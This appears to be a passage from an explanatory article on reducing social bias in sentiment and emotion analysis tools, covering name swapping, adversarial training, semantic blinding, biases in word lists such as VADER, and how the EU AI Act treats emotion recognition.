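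*Counter-GAP* (2023) tested swapping on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy held steady or rose on sentences designed to reveal bias, but swapping names lowered F1 on ordinary test data for all four models. The accuracy gap between men and women was easier to reduce than inconsistent answers when the gender changed, so a developer who checks only the gap could miss the remaining inconsistency.

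Swapping names hardly worked in *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), which expanded a set of questions about social situations to 16 times its size so that names from different demographic groups appeared equally often. BERT still treated the names differently after training on the expanded set. That data no longer favoured any group of names, so the remaining bias probably came from pretraining. Swapping can therefore also help to find the source of a bias, since any bias that remains afterwards is unlikely to come from the labels.

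### Hiding information from the model

Adversarial training aims to remove a trait, such as the writer's gender, from the classifier's internal representation of a text. A second model is trained to predict the trait from that representation, while the developer trains the classifier to predict sentiment and make the second model fail. The developer must decide how much accuracy to give up. The method requires training texts for which the trait is known. It also cannot restore information that a text lacks, so it would not help if men put less of their feelings into words.

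Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, points out that deletion, swapping and adversarial training all require the developer to name the bias in advance. The study's model does not require this, because it receives only each word's emotional value, part of speech and grammatical links to other words. The table shows how closely valence scores from this model and other tools correlated with human labels.

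| Texts | RoBERTa | Model without the words | Average of word values | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish political posts | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 | – |
| English sentences (EmoBank) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Plisiecki calls the loss slight, citing a fall in accuracy of 5.7 percentage points on Reddit comments. That figure understates the loss, because most comments do not express any given emotion, so a model that answers "no" is usually right. The share of emotional comments the model found was 21 percentage points lower than RoBERTa's. The model also handles grammar crudely. It scored "I am happy, and tall" at 0.69 out of 1 and "I am happy, and not tall" at 0.43, although "not" applies only to "tall".

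In return, most of the political bias disappeared. A regression in the study suggests that the new model removed about 78% of the original model's party and gender differences, although given the standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 100%. Individual names still affect the scores. In the study's published statistics, scores for politicians' names on their own varied about a fifth more than in the original model, but no longer along party lines. Scores for names in neutral sentences varied less than half as much as before. The program that estimates each word's emotional value is a pretrained model, so it can attach a value to a surname. The study did not test any model debiased by swapping or adversarial training, so it does not show which approach has the smallest downside.

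### Are word lists neutral?

Plisiecki and colleagues recommend lexicon-based tools as an "ideologically neutral alternative" for researchers who can accept lower accuracy. They argue that annotators rate words one at a time, without context that could bring in their politics, and that most emotional words have no political meaning. Anyone can also inspect the word list and correct a biased rating, which is far harder in a neural network.

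This argument is sound for politicians' names, which the lists normally do not score. The researcher only has to check for names that are also ordinary words, since a list that gives the verb "trump" a positive value would raise the score of every text about Donald Trump.

The word lists have biases too. EmoLex scored "young" more favourably than "old", and VADER gave lower scores to text about people with "hearing loss" and made more errors on men's posts than on women's. The lists can also skew political comparisons. A party that talks mostly about war and crime will score lower than one that talks about schools, even if both are equally hopeful about their own plans.

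Another possible bias affects people who write in a second language. They tend to choose English words that resemble words in their own language, so a French speaker may write "fatigue" where a German speaker writes "weariness". Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa (2019), in *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether such choices change the scores of VADER, Afinn, TextBlob and SentimentR. They paired each English noun of French, Spanish or Italian origin with a common synonym and put both into the sentence "Talking about OBJECT made me feel EMOTION", with 40 emotion words.

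SentimentR scored the two words differently in 133 of 292 French pairs and 6 of 32 Spanish pairs. TextBlob's valence scores differed in only 19 of the French pairs. No tool scored the two words differently in any of the 45 Italian pairs, because the tools' word lists contained none of those words. In one French pair, "deficit" received a more extreme score than "shortage".

Zhiltsova and colleagues then gave each word the same value as its synonym. This removed the differences for Spanish pairs in all four tools, and for French pairs in sentences about anger, fear and sadness. In sentences about joy, SentimentR and TextBlob still differed on some French pairs. For example, SentimentR scores the two words of "dress shop" separately, so it could not match the phrase to "boutique".

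The experiment shows how easily a developer can edit a word list, but it is weaker evidence of bias against non-native writers. The researchers tested no real texts by non-native writers, and native speakers use "deficit" too. Giving two synonyms equal values may also be wrong when they differ in tone. The study did not check whether the edits made the tools less accurate.

The choice between a word list and a trained model therefore depends on the comparison. For comparing how newspapers cover two parties, a word list avoids the most obvious danger, and its lower accuracy matters less with enough texts. If its errors are unrelated to party, a researcher needs about 2.4 times as many texts as with RoBERTa to detect the same difference, based on the correlations for Polish posts (0.88²/0.57²). Word lists have no such advantage for comparing old with young people, or men with women. They are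 also a poor choice for judging a single message, because errors cannot average out. Plisiecki and colleagues advise researchers who use a trained model to check their results with a word list. This takes little work, but if the two disagree, the researcher still has to find out which is wrong.

### Audits, documentation and the law

An audit can stop someone from using a model for a comparison that its bias would distort, although it doesn't remove the bias. It need not take much computing. The audit of the Polish model required 408 scores, 17 for each of 24 politicians, which a computer can produce in minutes. Plisiecki and colleagues urge researchers to repeat it on their own models before using them.

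With good documentation, the next user knows what to test. Mohammad lists fifty points for developers to consider, preferably well before they build anything. These points include whose emotion the system estimates, how the developer combined the annotators' labels, who is missing from the data and whether errors differ between groups. People affected by a score should also have a way to contest it. Mohammad warns against ethics washing, and a developer could complete such a list without changing the system.

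The European Union's AI Act requires little of this from text-only tools. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) interpret it in line with Article 3(39), which defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or movements.

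On this reading, the ban does not cover sentiment analysis of written text. It stops an employer from using software to infer anger from a worker's keystrokes or tone of voice, but not from scoring the words of the worker's emails. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the ban more broadly, and data protection and employment law still apply.

Outside workplaces and education, the Act treats biometric emotion recognition as high-risk. That rule does not cover text classifiers, but they can become high-risk through their use, for example if an employer uses one to select applicants or evaluate staff. Makers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and keep technical documentation.

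Those duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law moved the start date for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

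As of December 2026, the ban is in force, and organisations that use biometric emotion recognition where it is legal must tell the people exposed to it. The Act does not specifically require makers of ordinary text-only sentiment classifiers to test them for social bias or disclose who labelled their data.

The amendment makes bias audits easier but does not require them. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and political opinions, and the Act's exception for detecting bias used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. Orrick explains that the exception now covers AI models and systems more widely, provided that the data are strictly necessary and the developer first considers synthetic or less sensitive data, limits access and deletes the data in time. A developer could use the exception to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and perhaps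 to check whether annotators' party preferences affect their labels.
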